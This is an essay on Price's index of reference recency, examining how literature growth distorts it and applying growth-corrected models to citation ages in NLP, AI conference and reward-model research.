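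A journal's pooled index can misrepresent its typical paper, as it did for *Water Environment Research* in 2014. The journal's pooled index was 68%, among the five highest of the 6,707 journals that Zhang and Glänzel examined. Yet only 31% of its papers took more than half of their references from the previous five years. Its papers had either high or low indices, with few in between. Most of those with a high index had long reference lists, which dominated the pooled figure. By contrast, *The Washington Quarterly* had a pooled index of 78%, and 94% of its papers were above one half, so its pooled index does describe the typical paper.

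Pooling can also err in the other direction. Using 779 items published in *Scientometrics* between 1978 and 1992, Wouters got 41.7% with Price's method and 47.8% with Moed's. In 128 of them every reference was recent, in 29 none was, and the rest were scattered around 50%. When papers are averaged, one with two references, both recent, scores 100% and counts as much as one with 60. Zhang and Glänzel left out papers with fewer than ten references when they worked paper by paper. This seems sensible, though it removed about a third of the 1992 papers.

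The journal also shows how easily data from too few years can suggest a trend. Schubert and Maczelka had compared *Scientometrics* in 1980–81 with 1990–91, found that its Price index rose from 35% to 42%, and concluded that it was moving towards the harder sciences. Wouters calculated the index for every year and found that it fluctuated without a lasting rise or fall. Milojević and Leydesdorff (2012), in *Information Metrics (iMetrics)*, later found a faster research front in the quantitative study of science and information than in information science generally. But they compared neighbouring specialties, so their result doesn't support the earlier claim that the journal became harder over ten years.

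### Values from 1992 and 2014

Zhang and Glänzel's pooled values for a selection of their 15 fields appear below, with each field's rank in brackets.

| Field | 1992 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| General and internal medicine | 45.4% (2) | 37.9% (1) |
| Physics | 42.2% (4) | 34.7% (3) |
| Engineering | 39.0% (5) | 33.6% (8) |
| Social sciences, economic and political | 37.4% (7) | 24.6% (14) |
| Social sciences, general and regional | 35.5% (9) | 26.0% (13) |
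| Chemistry | 35.2% (10) | 35.7% (2) |
| Geosciences and space sciences | 34.6% (12) | 27.5% (12) |
| Mathematics | 28.9% (15) | 24.4% (15) |

The 1992 column fits poorly with Price's view that harder fields have a higher index, because both groups of social sciences rank above chemistry, biology and the geosciences. References in the economic and political group had the highest average age of all 15 fields, 16.1 years, yet the group's index was higher than that of chemistry, whose references averaged 10.8 years. Papers in the group seem to have cited a good deal of very recent material along with some very old books.

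By 2014 the order looked more like Price's, with only mathematics below the social sciences, but the margins were small. The geosciences were 1.5 points above the general and regional social sciences, and all 15 fields lay between 24% and 38%, a narrower range than the 1970 gap between physics and the social sciences would suggest.

Chemistry rose from tenth place to second over 22 years because other fields' indexes fell below its own, which moved by only half a point. More plausibly, chemists went on citing much as before while nearly everyone else began to cite older work. Reading the ranks as degrees of hardness would instead suggest that chemistry had become a much harder science.

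Index values are now far below those Price reported in 1970. Physics had an index of 60% to 70% in Price's chapter, 42% in 1992 and 35% in 2014, so by his scale it would now rank below his social sciences. The comparison isn't exact, because Price used 162 journals and Zhang and Glänzel used almost the whole of the Web of Science. But they calculated the 1992 and 2014 values by the same method from the same database, so those two can be compared directly. Even the highest of their 65 subfields, energy and fuels, reached only 41.6% in 2014.

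Zhang and Glänzel note that most subjects seem to have become softer, but they think it is premature to conclude that they have. Digitised archives and search engines have made old papers much easier to find, and early online release also affects the dates. Reference lists have also grown, from an average of 20.9 items to 36.6, which affects the index. In particle and nuclear physics, the average paper had 23.9 references in 1992, of which about 11 (45%) were recent. In 2014 it had 42.6, of which about 17 (40%) were recent. The number of recent references per paper rose by more than half, but the index fell because the number of older references rose even faster.

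The journals at the top of the 2014 table include some that Price would hardly have called hard science. *The Washington Quarterly* (78%) and *Survival* (70%) both publish essays on international security. These essays are about current events and naturally cite recent documents, which doesn't require a body of results in which each new paper builds on the last.

The index of the *Strategic Management Journal* fell from 80% in 1992, above the range Price gave for physics, to 29% in 2014, within his range for the humanities. The share of its papers with an index above 50% fell from 93% to 18%. It is hard to believe that management research went from being harder than physics to being as soft as the humanities in 22 years, though it may well have changed.

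## How the growth of a literature makes its references younger

The 60% to 70% that Price found for physics and biochemistry may have less to do with hardness than he thought, since papers may cite recent work simply because most papers are recent. In a 1965 note to his plot of the 1961 citations, Price conceded that the literature had probably grown faster since the First World War, and that the true immediacy effect might therefore be "somewhat smaller and sharper" than it looked. He did not calculate how much smaller, which requires knowing how old references would be if authors had no preference for any period.

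### Citing at random

Suppose authors pick references at random from everything published so far. The share of references at least *a* years old then equals the share of papers at least *a* years old. Ghaffari and Wilson (2023), in *A model for reference list length of scholarly articles*, write this share as P(t − a)/P(t), where P(t) is the number of papers published up to time t. If a field has 8,000 papers today and had 6,000 five years ago, about 75% of the references in its new papers will be at least five years old and 25% younger.

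When a literature doubles every D years, its size T years ago was 2^(−T/D) times its size today. If references are chosen at random from that literature, the share that are up to T years old is 1 − 2^(−T/D). With T = 5 and Price's doubling time of 13.5 years for science as a whole, that share is 23%. With a doubling time of two years, it is 82%, so the faster-growing field would score higher than physics on Price's 1970 scale even if its references were chosen at random.

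In a literature that doubles every D years, half of the papers appeared within the last D years, so references chosen at random have a median age equal to the doubling time. If a field's median reference age is well below its doubling time, growth alone can't explain how recent its references are. Price estimated that his index would be 22% to 39% with no preference for recent papers, which corresponds to doubling times of about 14 to seven years.

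These formulas use elapsed time, but the Price index counts ages 0 to 5 in calendar years, so it covers up to six years of papers. Using six years raises the two baselines to 27% and 88%.

Ghaffari and Wilson tested random citing on chemistry, mathematics, economics and oncology. They used each field's growth to predict the mean age of the references in papers from 2016, counting only references published since 2006, and compared the prediction with 30 sampled articles per field. They predicted 5.4 years for mathematics and found 5.2, predicted 5.7 for oncology and found 4.8, and predicted 4.6 for economics and found 5.4. They considered the fit good for such small samples.

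The test is lenient, though, because with a ten-year limit any fairly even spread of ages gives a mean near five. The limit also excludes references more than ten years old, which are the easiest to check random citing against. If the literature doubled every 13.5 years, about 60% of random references would be that old. Milojević found about 60% in mathematics, but about 30% in astronomy and ecology. So random citing may roughly describe mathematicians, whose old theorems stay usable, but it seems to describe astronomers and ecologists poorly unless their literatures were growing more than twice as fast as that.

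### Adding obsolescence

Now suppose that a paper's chance of being cited also halves every H years. For every new paper there are 2^(−a/D) papers of age *a*, and each has 2^(−a/H) times a new paper's chance of being cited. Multiplying the two shows that the number of references halves for every h years back, where

1/h = 1/D + 1/H.

The share of references up to T years old is then 1 − 2^(−T/h). In a growing literature the observed half-life h is always shorter than H, because newer papers also outnumber older ones.

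Maurice Line published an equivalent correction in 1970, distinguishing apparent from real obsolescence. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, illustrates the distinction with a literature that grows by 5% a year and has a median citation age of seven years. A librarian might want to clear out papers after seven years, although readers would go on using them for almost 14. The formula gives the same result, because growth of 5% a year means doubling every 14.2 years, and 1/7 − 1/14.2 is about 1/13.8.

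The same calculation quantifies Price's caveat. He estimated that citations to recent papers halved for every six years back from 1961. With a doubling time for the literature (D) of 13.5 years, the halving time corrected for growth (H) is 10.8 years. If the literature was doubling every ten years by then, H would be 15 years, and the immediacy effect, measured as a yearly rate of decline, would be a little over a quarter smaller. Growth alone would explain the whole decline only if the literature had doubled every six years, but Price's counts usually gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years.

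Egghe (1993), in *On the influence of growth on obsolescence*, proved that faster growth makes a literature appear to age faster in synchronous counts, which use the ages of references in current papers, and more slowly in diachronous counts, which follow a set of papers forward. New papers take up more of the reference lists, leaving a smaller share for old ones, but they are also additional sources of citations to papers already in print.

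Golosovsky and Solomon (2014), in *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, derived the conversion between the ages of references and the ages of citations received when both the number of papers and the length of reference lists grow exponentially. They estimated that in physics the number of papers grows by 4.6% a year and the length of reference lists by 2%. At those rates, a six-year half-life in the reference lists would correspond to a 14-year half-life in the citations that a given set of papers receives.

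### What an index of 60% implies

If a field has a Price index of 60%, then 2^(−5/h) = 0.4, so the observed half-life h is 3.8 years. What this half-life implies about the field's authors depends on how fast their literature is growing.

| Doubling time | Index under random citing | What an index of 60% implies about a paper's chance of being cited |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 years | 23% | halves every 5.3 years |
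| 10 years | 29% | halves every 6.1 years |
| 5 years | 50% | halves every 15.5 years |
| 3.8 years | 60% | does not change with age |
| 2 years | 82% | doubles every 4.2 years |

Price's index is the share of references to work published in the last five years. If authors cited at random, the index would be about 23% in a field whose literature doubles every 13.5 years and about 82% in one whose literature doubles every two years. Suppose both fields have the same index, well above 23% but below 82%. Authors in the slower-growing field then strongly prefer recent work, while those in the faster-growing field prefer older work, even though the two fields are equally hard by Price's standard.

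Two fields with the same citing habits can also have different indices because their literatures grow at different rates. Suppose a paper's chance of being cited halves every ten years in both fields. If one literature doubles every 20 years and the other every five, their indices are 41% and 65%, which is about the gap between Price's social sciences and his physics. That doesn't make his ranking an artefact of growth, since physics would have needed a doubling time of under four years to reach 60% without any preference for recent papers. But indices in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret without growth rates. Price's social science journals clustered around 42%, which a literature doubling every 6.4 years would reach without any such preference.

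### Where the formulas fail

The formulas assume steady exponential growth, but real literatures speed up, slow down and have a beginning. If a literature doubles every 13.5 years but started only 20 years ago, random citing gives an index of about 35%, because there are no older papers to cite. The index falls to 24.5% when the literature is 50 years old and to about 23% after a century, so it can fall for decades without any change in citing habits. Egghe (2010), in *A model showing the increase in time of the average and median*, proved from an exponential growth model that the mean and median reference age rise over time while the Price index falls. Where growth is uneven, it is safer to count the papers and use P(t − a)/P(t) directly.

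It is also often unclear which literature authors draw on. A new specialty may double every two years while its authors take half of their references from older neighbouring fields that double every 13.5 years. The random baseline for that mixture is about 52%, compared with 82% for the specialty alone, so an index of 60% would again suggest a preference for recent work. Finding out which baseline applies requires counting the references to each literature.

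Authors also can't cite papers they haven't seen. If a new paper takes a year to reach other people's reference lists, the share of recent references expected from random citing drops from 82% to 75% when the literature doubles every two years, and from 23% to 19% when it doubles every 13.5 years. This delay may explain part of the apparent preference for older work in a fast-growing field. Another part may come from readers who can't keep up, or from new papers that are on average less worth citing.

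New papers usually gain citations before they lose them, so their chance of being cited does not halve at a constant rate. *Unraveling the dynamics of growth, aging and inflation for citations* (2017) reports exponential ageing in the long run but departures from it in roughly the first three years, the period that matters most in a fast-moving field. Egghe's *Price index and its relation to the mean and median reference age* (1997) showed that the mean or the median alone determines the index under exponential ageing, but not under a more realistic lognormal curve, which rises to an early peak and then has a long tail. The ten references used earlier have an index of 60%, from which the exponential formula predicts a median of 3.8 years and a mean of 5.5. The actual median is close, at 3.5, but the actual mean is 8.1 because the list includes more old classics than the formula allows for.

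### A century of reference lists

The long series that Larivière and colleagues compiled shows how the age of references changes with the growth of the literature. In both world wars the number of papers fell and references became older, because authors had little new work to cite and cited prewar papers instead. In natural science and engineering, the median age of references then rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than seven in 2004, with nearly all of the increase after 1970. In medicine it rose only to 5.5. The Price index had been falling since the mid-1950s.

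Price and Line had both suggested that faster science would make papers obsolete sooner, so the increasing age of references was a surprise. The share of references to papers 11 to 20 years old was already rising in 1960, so online archives cannot be the only cause, though Larivière and colleagues accept that they helped by making old papers easier to find.

Their main explanation is the growth of the literature. They compared the average age of all papers in their database with the average age of the papers cited. The average age of all papers rose until 1945, fell until the mid-1970s as the literature grew quickly, and rose again from 1980 as growth levelled off. The average age of cited papers followed roughly the same pattern, "as if cited papers were randomly taken from the basket of existing papers". Ghaffari and Wilson accept this mechanism but object to the claim that the useful life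 of papers has lengthened, because slower growth makes references older even if each paper ages as before.

Growth explains the direction of these changes better than it explains the ages themselves. If authors cited papers at random, a median age of 4.5 years would mean that the literature of 1955 doubled every 4.5 years, which is far too fast. If it doubled every ten years, H was about 8.2 years. With H unchanged, the median reaches seven once the doubling time has lengthened to about 48 years, or growth of 1.4% a year, which is possible for a literature that was levelling off. But if the doubling time in 1955 was 13.5 years, H was 6.8 years, and even a complete halt in growth would raise the median only to 6.8. In that case, authors must also have become somewhat more willing to cite older papers. Whether growth alone can explain the rise therefore depends on the growth rate in 1955, which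 nobody knows very exactly.

Astronomy's references had been getting older since the early 1970s, like those in other fields, but they started to get younger in 1991, the year arXiv opened. Nuclear and particle physics followed in the mid-1990s. Larivière and colleagues attribute this to preprints, which let researchers read and cite new results months sooner. This is plausible, but arXiv began as a service for high-energy physicists, so their references should have started getting younger first. The comparison also doesn't correct for growth within the two fields, and a burst of new papers in the 1990s would have had the same effect.

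### Evidence of a real preference

If a literature grew steadily and authors cited it at random, the number of references would fall by the same proportion with each year back in time. Marton (1985), in *Obsolescence or immediacy?*, studied five leading journals in each of seven life science disciplines and found that references declined faster over the first five to ten years than later. He took this as support for Price's immediacy factor, the idea that authors pay extra attention to new papers, and not as a sign that papers become obsolete when their citations then fall.

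Price's account predicts the bend in the curve, but as Price cautioned, a recent speeding up of the literature's growth would also produce one. Marton also found that the decline was steeper in disciplines with a higher ratio of three-year-old to four-year-old references. This is weak confirmation, because the ratio itself measures how steep the decline is.

Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, corrected for growth directly. They counted the references from 2013 papers in the Web of Science to each earlier year, then divided each count by the number of papers published in that earlier year. If every paper had the same chance of being cited, the ratio would be the same for every year. Instead it followed a lognormal curve, and the pattern held when they repeated the measurement for 30 different years. A lognormal curve falls steeply after its peak and then by a smaller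 and smaller proportion each year, which is consistent with both Price's nearly level archive and the 1% a year that Griffith attributed to ageing. Their result is the best evidence that the preference for recent work is real, at least for science as a whole.

Researchers also describe a preference for recent papers. Traag cites interviews in which most scholars told Herman (2004) that they search only a couple of years back, because otherwise colleagues would not consider them up to date, and reach older work by following the references in what they find. This is very different from choosing papers at random.

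Growth may also affect how fast papers age. According to Traag, Parolo and colleagues (2015) found that attention to papers fades faster than it used to when time is measured in years, but at a steady rate when it is measured in the number of papers published since. *Publication Boost in Web of Science Journals* (Šubelj and Fiala, 2017) reported something similar in physics and computer science. The citation curves of computer science papers changed greatly between 1975 and 2005, but most of the change disappeared when Šubelj and Fiala divided by the number of papers published in each citing year. Their result for computer science is less secure because they left out conference proceedings, where much of the field's work is published.

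If newer papers push older ones out, as this suggests, H is not fixed for a field and should shorten as growth speeds up. Price's figures were 10.8 years for H and 13.5 years for the doubling time, a ratio of 0.8. At the same ratio, a field doubling every two years would have an H of 1.6 years and a Price index of about 98%, so a score of 60% there would be even further below the score expected from its growth. Ghaffari and Wilson wrote that it would be very interesting to try their model on a fast-growing field that began within the last 20 years.

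## How recent the references of AI and alignment papers are

Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, is close to the kind of fast-growing field on which Ghaffari and Wilson wanted to test their model. Bibliometricians have also studied the age of references more in NLP than in any other part of AI, partly because the field's main society, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), keeps an open archive of its papers, the ACL Anthology.

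Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, looked up the references of the 71,568 papers in the Anthology up to January 2022 in Semantic Scholar, a free database run by the Allen Institute for AI. About 62% of the cited papers came from the five years before the citing paper, and about 17% were more than ten years old. On Price's 1970 scale, that would put NLP alongside physics and biochemistry. The average paper's references had a mean age of 6.0 years. The most common age was one year, and beyond that the number of references halved with about every four years of age.

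The share of references in NLP papers that were at least ten years old rose, with a dip around 2000, to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021. Singh and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the arrival of deep neural networks, and later of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They worried about "citational amnesia", a version of Garfield's phrase from 1980, meaning a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work that is more than a few years old. They said they couldn't measure this, because someone has to judge what is relevant and good, so they measured only how much old work NLP papers cite.

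Part of the drop in the share of old references, from 30% to 17.5%, comes from longer reference lists. Lists grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021, so a paper with 20 references in 2014 corresponds to one with about 28 in 2021. The first would have six old references and the second about five, while the number of newer ones would rise from 14 to 23. NLP papers therefore cut back on older work less than the percentages suggest.

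### Forgetting or growth

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, objected that NLP was being singled out. They collected about 300,000 papers posted to arXiv between 2013 and 2022 in 15 categories, four of them in AI, and again took the references from Semantic Scholar. They averaged the ages of the references within each paper and then across papers. The table below lists these averages with each category's doubling time, calculated from their yearly paper counts.

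| arXiv category | Papers, 2013 | Papers, 2022 | Doubling time | Mean age, 2013 | Mean age, 2022 | Median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and language (NLP) | 219 | 7,133 | 1.8 years | 10.9 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Computer vision | 662 | 14,625 | 2.0 years | 9.5 | 5.9 | 4 |
| Machine learning | 696 | 13,754 | 2.1 years | 10.9 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Cryptography and security | 460 | 2,843 | 3.4 years | 9.7 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
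| Data structures and algorithms | 704 | 1,237 | 11 years | 13.0 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Partial differential equations | 2,211 | 3,952 | 11 years | 14.9 | 17.2 | 12 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | 4,642 | 5,174 | over 50 years | 10.3 | 13.7 | 8 |

While references became much more recent in the AI categories, they became older in the slow-growing ones, as Egghe's exponential model predicts for a literature that keeps accumulating papers.

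Nguyen and Eger report that the mean age across the four AI categories fell from above 12 years to below 7. One category, "artificial intelligence", raises the starting figure. Its mean was 17.6 years in 2013 and 12.2 in 2014, and its number of papers fell from 1,383 to 663. The most likely reason is that someone uploaded a batch of old papers in 2013, since a 1995 paper posted that year would have no reference younger than about 18 years by this measure. Without that category, the mean falls from 10.5 to 6.6 years, or by 37% instead of 45%.

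Their explanation is that AI is a fast-moving field. Submissions to the main ACL conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so, they wrote, 2022 held about five years of work at the 2013 rate. They also argued that new results make old ones out of date sooner. Their example is the automatic scoring of machine-generated text, where researchers long relied on methods from the early 2000s, then quickly replaced them in the late 2010s.

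The claim that a field is growing quickly is different from the claim that its papers quickly become obsolete. Papers can also become obsolete because researchers forget them, not only because newer work replaces them. The ages of references can't distinguish the two, since superseded and overlooked papers both go uncited.

Judging by the table, growth of the literature could explain most of the recency of references in AI papers. If papers cited earlier work at random, the median age of their references would equal the doubling time of the literature. In the three AI categories, the median is three or four years and the doubling time is about two, so the references are older than a random draw from the same category would be. By this measure, AI researchers show no preference for recent work. In particle physics, where the number of new papers hardly grew, the median of eight years is far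 below the doubling time, which does indicate such a preference.

That conclusion is too strong, though, because arXiv counts exaggerate how fast AI grew. In 2013 many NLP researchers published in conference proceedings and never posted to arXiv, and by 2022 most had started to. ACL submissions grew more slowly, doubling every 3.8 years. At that rate random citing predicts a Price index of 60%, very close to the 62% that Singh and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since their figure pools papers from several decades and NLP authors also cite machine learning, which was growing faster. But even with the slower growth rate, little of the recency is left to be explained by a preference for new work or by amnesia.

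If growth in the number of papers was lowering the mean age of references, that age should have stopped falling when growth slowed, and it did. The number of NLP papers on arXiv grew by 34% in 2020, 18% in 2021 and 8% in 2022, while the mean age of their references was 6.3, 6.1 and 6.2 years. The means for computer vision and machine learning rose slightly in 2022. Nguyen and Eger also saw the flattening, but interpreted it as an exponential decay reaching its floor. I would not rely on three data points for either interpretation.

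Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) replied with a wider comparison in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled 1% of the papers from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, using OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers. In many fields, the share of references more than ten years old began to fall from its peak between 2015 and 2019. The fall was largest in NLP (12.8%) and machine learning (5.5%), and smaller in linguistics, mathematics and psychology. Linguistics and mathematics grew much more slowly than NLP, so if the declines there are real, something besides growth is causing them. Wahle and colleagues mention easier access to preprints and pressure from reviewers to cite new papers as possible causes.

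The two studies disagree about mathematics, where Nguyen and Eger found references getting older. They used preprints from a single branch of mathematics, while Wahle and colleagues used a thin sample of everything that OpenAlex labels as mathematics. The mean reference age of NLP papers also differs between databases. Wahle and colleagues put it at 9.4 years over their whole period, against 6.0 in the Anthology, probably because the OpenAlex label includes many papers that the ACL never published.

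To test whether growth explained the trend, Wahle and colleagues divided each field's mean reference age by the logarithm of its number of papers. The adjusted figure for NLP still fell by 10.4%, and they concluded that growth does not directly drive the trend. But the division doesn't correct for growth. If a field goes from 1,000 papers a year to 2,000 while its mean reference age stays at ten years, the adjusted figure falls by 9%, as if authors had turned to newer work. In fact, growth should have made the references younger, so authors must have reached further back to keep the mean at ten. A proper correction would compare the ages with what the field's growth rate predicts, and a field's size is a poor guide to its growth rate.

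Some of the evidence on the other side is no better. Nguyen and Eger also report that the share of references at least ten years old in NLP falls from 14% to about 3%. In the same data, papers on partial differential equations in 2013 have a median reference age of ten years, so about half of their references should be at least that old, but the reported share is only 17%. These percentages therefore look unreliable, although the means and medians look sound.

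On balance, the growth of AI explains most of the fall in reference ages within AI, and the case for amnesia depends on the smaller declines outside AI. NLP papers still cite some old work. Wahle and colleagues found that the mathematics and linguistics work they cite is 13 years old on average, compared with about four years for engineering.

### Funding, subfields and reasons for citing

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers cite slightly newer work than other AI papers. The study covered 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using Scopus data and the funders named in the acknowledgements. For papers from 2018 to 2022, the mean reference age was 4.79 years with industry funding, 4.92 with other funding and 5.03 with none.

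They describe this as a larger recency bias in industry-funded work. The gap between the first and last figures is about three months, which is less than the error from counting in whole years, although these errors should mostly cancel out over so many papers. The mix of subjects could also produce the gap. NLP and computer vision supplied 58% of the industry-funded papers, and both have younger references than machine learning, where more than half of the papers had no funding. A comparison within each subject would settle whether the mix is responsible. The overall level is more useful than the gap, because it shows that the typical reference age at the main AI conferences was about five years just before ChatGPT.

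Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five subfields using 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. They counted the days each paper took to collect 25 citations. The average fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, and computer vision was the fastest subfield.

This measures how quickly new work gets cited, not how old the cited work is, and it exaggerates the speedup in two ways. When more papers come out each year, a paper reaches 25 citations sooner even if its share of all citations stays the same. The average also includes only papers that have reached 25 citations. A slow paper from 2005 has had two decades to get there, but a slow paper from 2022 hasn't had time, so the average for recent years includes only the quick ones. Some of the 450 days must come from this, but finding out how many would require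 following the recent papers for longer.

The age of a cited paper also depends on why it is cited. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked by three people, to sort the citations in 1,746 papers from the main NLP conferences of 2025 by purpose. Papers cited for contrast, for instance because the new method was meant to beat theirs, were 2.25 years old on average, compared with 2.93 years for papers cited in support and 3.07 for those cited as background.

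This makes sense in a field where a new method has to outperform the latest ones. Nguyen and Eger similarly found that the references Semantic Scholar classes as highly influential on the citing paper were 0.8 years younger than the rest. The NLP reference ages for 2025 are about half of the six years measured on arXiv in 2022. Some of that difference is probably real, following the rush into language models, but Liu and colleagues counted every in-text citation, so a recent baseline cited six times in one paper counts six times.

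### Reward models

None of these studies measures reference age for alignment as a whole. The nearest is *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), which covers reward models, one of alignment's central tools. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Companies use this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. However, a lot of reward-model research is only about making models more capable, and much of alignment, such as its theoretical work, doesn't involve reward models.

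Gehrmann compared the literature on reward models with the literature on two related topics, evaluation metrics and "LLM-as-a-judge". Evaluation metrics also score a model's output, but they are used to report its quality rather than to train the model. In LLM-as-a-judge, a large language model does the scoring. For each topic, he took up to 300 papers a year for 2021 to 2025 from a Semantic Scholar search, which gave roughly 10,000 references per topic and year. The figures for LLM-as-a-judge are much less reliable because the search found only 8, 25 and 43 papers on it in the last three years.

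The last two columns of the table below come from the growth formula. They show the doubling time at which random citing alone would produce the observed share of references under two years old, and the mean reference age expected at that doubling time.

| Literature | Mean reference age, 2025 | Under two years old | Doubling time that would explain this share | Mean age at that doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
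| Reward models | 3.6 years | 62.2% | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 3.8 years | 68.5% | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Evaluation metrics | 5.0 years | 46.8% | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |

For reward models, setting 1 − 2^(−2/D) equal to 0.622 gives a doubling time D of 1.4 years. If the literature these papers draw on doubles every 1.4 years, choosing references at random would put 62.2% of them in the last two years. The figure therefore shows a preference for recent work only if the literature grows more slowly than that.

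The 1.4-year doubling time is uncertain because databases usually record only the year a paper was published. "Less than two years" then means ages 0 and 1, which for a paper from the middle of 2025 covers only the year and a half of literature since the start of 2024. Using 1.5 years in the formula lowers the doubling time to 1.1 years.

The growth rate of the reward-model literature is harder to find. Gehrmann counted papers on Google Scholar that contain the phrase and describes the growth as exponential, but he gives no rate, and his own sample can't be used to estimate one because it is capped at 300 papers a year. The nearest published counts are for arXiv, where the number of machine learning papers doubled every 2.1 years from 2013 to 2022. Of the papers posted in that period, 46% dated from its last two years. Compared with that baseline, 62.2% would show a clear preference for recent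 work.

But research on reward models almost certainly grew faster than machine learning as a whole. Hardly anyone worked on reward models for language before 2020, and interest grew quickly after ChatGPT. Reward model papers also draw on two literatures, with nearly 40% of their references going to papers on rewards or reinforcement learning. If that 40% came from a literature doubling every year and the rest from one doubling every 2.1 years, random citing would put about 59% of the references under two years old. That is too close to 62.2% for the figure to be evidence of a preference in either direction. The one-year doubling time is a guess, but a plausible one, since the number of judging papers in the sample went from 8 to 43 in two years, doubling about every ten months.

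The number of papers mentioning evaluation metrics fell in 2024, and a literature that has stopped growing has only a small share of papers under two years old. Yet nearly half of the references in the evaluation-metric papers are that recent. So this field may well have the stronger preference for new work, even though its references are older. But here too, papers cite a good deal from outside the field, including the fast-growing literature on the language models whose output they evaluate.

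Gehrmann took the reward-model figures as a sign that the research is moving quickly and that new results soon make benchmarks irrelevant. The figures also fit a literature that hardly existed five years ago. If papers cited at random from a literature doubling every 1.4 years, their references would have a mean age of 2.1 years, but the observed mean is 3.6. The 38% of references that are two years old or more must therefore average about eight and a half years. Reward-model papers seem to cite mostly very recent work and a smaller share of much older work, which is closer to Price's picture of a research front and an archive than the single percentage suggests.

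### One reference list counted by hand

The reference list of Gehrmann's own paper is alphabetical, so its last 47 entries, from Reiter to Zouhar, aren't selected by date. Measured from 2025, 29 of the 47 are no more than five years old, which gives a Price index of 62%. The median age is four years and the mean is 5.1, pulled up by a 1992 article on reinforcement learning.

Only 15 of the entries, or 32%, are less than two years old, about half the share he found in reward-model papers. The paper argues that reward-model researchers should learn from two decades of work on evaluation, so it cites older work than they do.

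Of the 47 entries, 39 (83%) appeared in journals, conference proceedings or workshops. Six (13%) are listed only as preprints, one is a textbook, and one is xAI's description of its Grok 4 model. None are blog or forum posts. These entries come from part of a single reference list, so they don't represent AI and alignment papers in general. A paper on the theory of alignment, or on the risk that AI systems will deceive their developers, would probably cite more informal writing.

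### What distorts the measure

One of those 47 entries is a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Gehrmann cites it as a 2024 ICLR conference paper, while Liu and colleagues cite it as a 2023 preprint. In a 2025 reference list, it counts as "less than two years old" only if it is dated to 2024.

A gap between a paper's recorded date and the date it became public can change the results a lot in a field with such young references. Suppose the ages of the references in reward-model papers follow the exponential curve that gives 62.2% under two years. If every cited paper had become public six months before its recorded date, the true share would be about 52%, even though the cited papers are the same.

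Databases also get dates wrong. In the list of most-cited papers that Li and colleagues drew from OpenAlex, the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, is dated 2017. A reference to it in a 2025 paper would appear to be 8 years old instead of 11. Li and colleagues also warn that OpenAlex can count different versions of one paper separately. Errors like these partly cancel out in large samples, but a database that regularly takes the latest version of a paper will make references look younger.

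Missing references are another problem. Nguyen and Eger checked some Semantic Scholar reference lists by hand and found that the database left out some references and attached others to the wrong paper. These errors were more common for older publications. Their queries also timed out so often that they had references for only about half of the machine learning papers. Liu and colleagues matched 87% of human references to a database of publications and left out the rest.

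The missing references are probably not typical. Forum posts and items like Grok 4's documentation, which has an age of 0, are the sort that would go missing. Their absence makes alignment's references look older than they are, while late publication dates have the opposite effect. How far the two effects offset each other is unknown.

Language models are a newer source of distortion, since authors now ask them to suggest references. Liu and colleagues removed the citing sentences from their 1,746 papers and had six models replace them, citing as many real papers as the originals did. When the models cited papers for contrast, their choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the papers people cited for contrast. The age gap was smaller for other kinds of citation. The models also tended to choose papers that already had many citations.

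Some of this was unavoidable, because all of the test papers came out after the models' training data ended, and a model can't recall a paper that wasn't in its training data. But Liu and colleagues report that the pattern persisted among cited works old enough to be in that data. They also gave one model live web search, which hardly changed the tone of its citations, though that is little evidence of whether search would make its choices more recent.

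The experiment covers only the references that models suggest, and authors may leave those out of their published papers. Even modest use could still matter, because some of the measured differences are small. If authors took one reference in ten from a model, and each was three years older than the paper they would have picked themselves, the mean reference age would rise by 0.3 years, which is more than the gap between industry-funded and unfunded papers.

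## Whether citing recent work shows that a field is cumulative

Growth explains much of the recency of references in AI and alignment papers, though perhaps not all of it. Price would have taken any remaining preference for new work as a sign of cumulation. He and several American sociologists assembled the argument for this in the 1970s:

1. In a cumulative field, researchers quickly settle whether a new result is right.
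2. Authors of later papers absorb the settled results into their own work.
3. Authors therefore need to cite only the newer papers.
4. So a field whose references are young is a cumulative one.

In his 1970 chapter, Price linked exact and fairly certain findings to close interaction among researchers at a front. Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton explained in 1973 how older papers drop out of use. In a passage quoted by Franssen and Wouters, they defined codification as "the consolidation of empirical knowledge into succinct and interdependent theoretical formulations". They argued that codified fields build the essentials of past work into new formulations and tend to obliterate the original versions. For example, engineers use Newton's laws without citing the *Principia*.

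In 1978, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich concluded that heavy citing of recent work indicates that a science is growing cumulatively, because researchers who need not keep returning to first principles are more likely to find something new. They also described it, more cautiously, as an indicator of conditions necessary for rapid advance, and a field can meet those conditions without advancing.

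Even if the premises are true, they show only that cumulative fields have young references. Concluding that a field is cumulative because its references are young also requires that other fields seldom have young references. Suppose 80% of cumulative fields have them and 40% of other fields do. Someone who starts at even odds that a field is cumulative should raise the chance to 67% on learning that its references are young. If 70% of other fields have young references, the chance rises to only 53%.

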